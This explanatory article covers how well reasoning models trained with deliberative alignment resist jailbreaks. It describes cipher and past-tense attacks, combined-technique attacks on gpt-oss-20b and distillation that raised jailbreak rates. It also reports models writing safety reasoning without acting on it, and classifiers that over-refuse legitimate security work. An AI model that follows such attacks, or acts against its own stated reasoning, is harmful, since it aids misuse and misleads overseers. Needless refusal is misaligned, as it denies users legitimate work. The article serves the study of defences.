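Reasoning could help with unfamiliar disguises because the model can work out what the user wants and then check it against a rule. In an example published by OpenAI, a user sends a request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its private reasoning, identifies the attempt to trick it and refuses.

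#### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. The company says the training generalises strongly to situations outside the training data, but its announcement includes no separate success rates for encodings or languages left out of training. The cipher example shows that the method can work on an encoded request, but not how often it does, or whether the training data included similar ciphers.

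The blogger thezvi also points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the test jailbreaks were designed against models without this training. Attackers who know that a model reasons about rules can attack that reasoning instead.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion independently tested the past-tense attack on o1-mini and o1-preview, with 20 attempts per request. It succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview according to the GPT-4 judge, and on 50% for both models according to the Llama judge. These rates apply to the whole service, because an OpenAI filter blocked many requests before they reached the models.

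In the summaries of their reasoning, the models often identified a request as possibly harmful but answered because it referred to history. This suggests that they recognized the disguised request but misapplied the rule. Clearer rules about historical questions might fix this mistake, but better decoding or translation would not. The answers also tended to be less specific than those of other models, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that some did not break OpenAI's rules. The high rates therefore overstate how much useful help an attacker would have received.

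*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) reports another limit, found by training models to imitate the safety reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models learned the pattern of reasoning but could keep unsafe behaviour from their base models. A model can evidently write sensible reasoning about safety without always acting on it. This may be less of a problem for OpenAI's method, which uses larger models and includes a stage of reinforcement learning.

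Training a model to copy another model's refusals can make it easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three small open-weight models on refusals from o1-mini in many languages. Jailbreak success rose by as much as 16.6 percentage points.

### Combined techniques against a reasoning model

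In April 2026, Shida and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-20b by combining three techniques. The model had been through deliberative alignment as well as training on human feedback. They argue that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses its existing abilities without removing any. On this view, the model can still produce harmful text, and an unfamiliar combination of techniques can make it likely to do so again.

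The argument explains why jailbreaks remain possible, but it doesn't show which ones will work. Training can change the probability of a refusal for many kinds of prompt or only a few. On-policy consistency training, for example, only changes probabilities, yet it stopped nearly all the attacks in Han and colleagues' tests.

Shida and colleagues say that the model resisted each technique individually, but they give a separate result for only one of the three. Two techniques together succeeded in as many categories as all three, so adding more did not always help. The researchers suggest that the extra tasks left the model with too little capacity for reasoning about safety. They could have tested this by giving the model more time to reason or by replacing the tasks with harmless ones of equal difficulty. The study shows that deliberative alignment did not make this model safe against combined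 attacks, but it tested only one model with 70 prompts, so it provides little evidence of how common the failure is.

### How well do current models resist?

Many of the models in these experiments are small or several years old. Much of the evidence on newer commercial models comes from their developers, who have had to make their tests harder as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic added more difficult safety tests for Claude Opus 4.6 because models were scoring close to perfect on the old ones, which made it hard to tell from those scores which model was safer. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests less often than other recent Claude models.

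Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 handled requests covered by the company's usage policy about as well as earlier models did. The company had also updated its tests of longer conversations to reflect new methods of attack.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) is an outside test of two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. The testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the testers concluded that the remaining weakness was larger than overall averages suggest. A model can fail often in one category and still have a low average failure rate if it resists nearly everything in most others.

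#### The model and its filters

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether the model refused a request or a filter stopped it. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. Tests of the public service therefore measure the model and the classifiers together, unless the results record which of them stopped each request.

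Anthropic's releases offer a way to separate the effects of training from those of safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Its automated tests found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and the company expects the same of Fable 5. Misaligned behaviour here includes deception by the model as well as cooperation with misuse, so the tests do not measure jailbreak resistance alone. Sending the same disguised requests to both versions would be more informative, because any difference in their responses would come mainly from the safeguards.

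The same arrangement continued with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the models' September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This result applies to the model with its safeguards and does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

A jailbreak's severity is different from its success rate. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's proposed scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which depend on how much ability a jailbreak gives the attacker and how wide a range of tasks it helps with. A method that often produces mildly harmful text could rank below one that rarely works but gives serious help with an attack.

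### Filters around the model

A filter gives the service a second chance when the model fails to refuse. If $m$ is the chance that the model answers a harmful request and $f$ is the chance that the filter misses it when the model does, then:

$$P(\text{harmful answer gets through})=m\times f$$

If the model answers 10% of disguised requests and the filter misses 5% of those, 0.5% get through. The filter's benefit depends on its miss rate $f$ on the requests that the model wrongly answers, which may be higher than its average miss rate. If the same disguises fool both the model and the filter, $f$ might be 50%, and 5% of disguised requests would get through.

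Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that rejecting harmful answers seems easier than preparing for every possible wording of a request. A useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form, however unusual the question, but a filter on answers can catch it only if it can read that form. Developers can also update such a filter without retraining the main model and risking its other abilities.

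Shida and colleagues propose checking unusually complex requests more closely. They did not test this, and many legitimate tasks, such as reviewing a contract or a large program, are also complex.

#### The cost to ordinary users

Filters make mistakes, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the rest would flag 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would catch more harmful requests but also raise more false alarms.

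False refusals mostly affect people who work in sensitive fields. Debugging software, investigating an intrusion and teaching security can all resemble preparation for an attack. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic counts such work as harmless but gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so the classifiers can block a request whose safety is unclear. Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, according to Anthropic, but its classifiers are still triggered more easily than those on Opus 5.

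The service can make a false alarm less disruptive by passing the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early figures from Anthropic showing that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to Opus 4.8. The figures don't show how many of the switches were mistakes. Switches are probably much more common for security researchers than for people who want help with an essay. Interconnects describes the filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, though the service notifies users when a filter intervenes.

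The main filters on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity and biology. On other subjects, such as fraud or harassment, the service presumably relies more on the model's own refusals.
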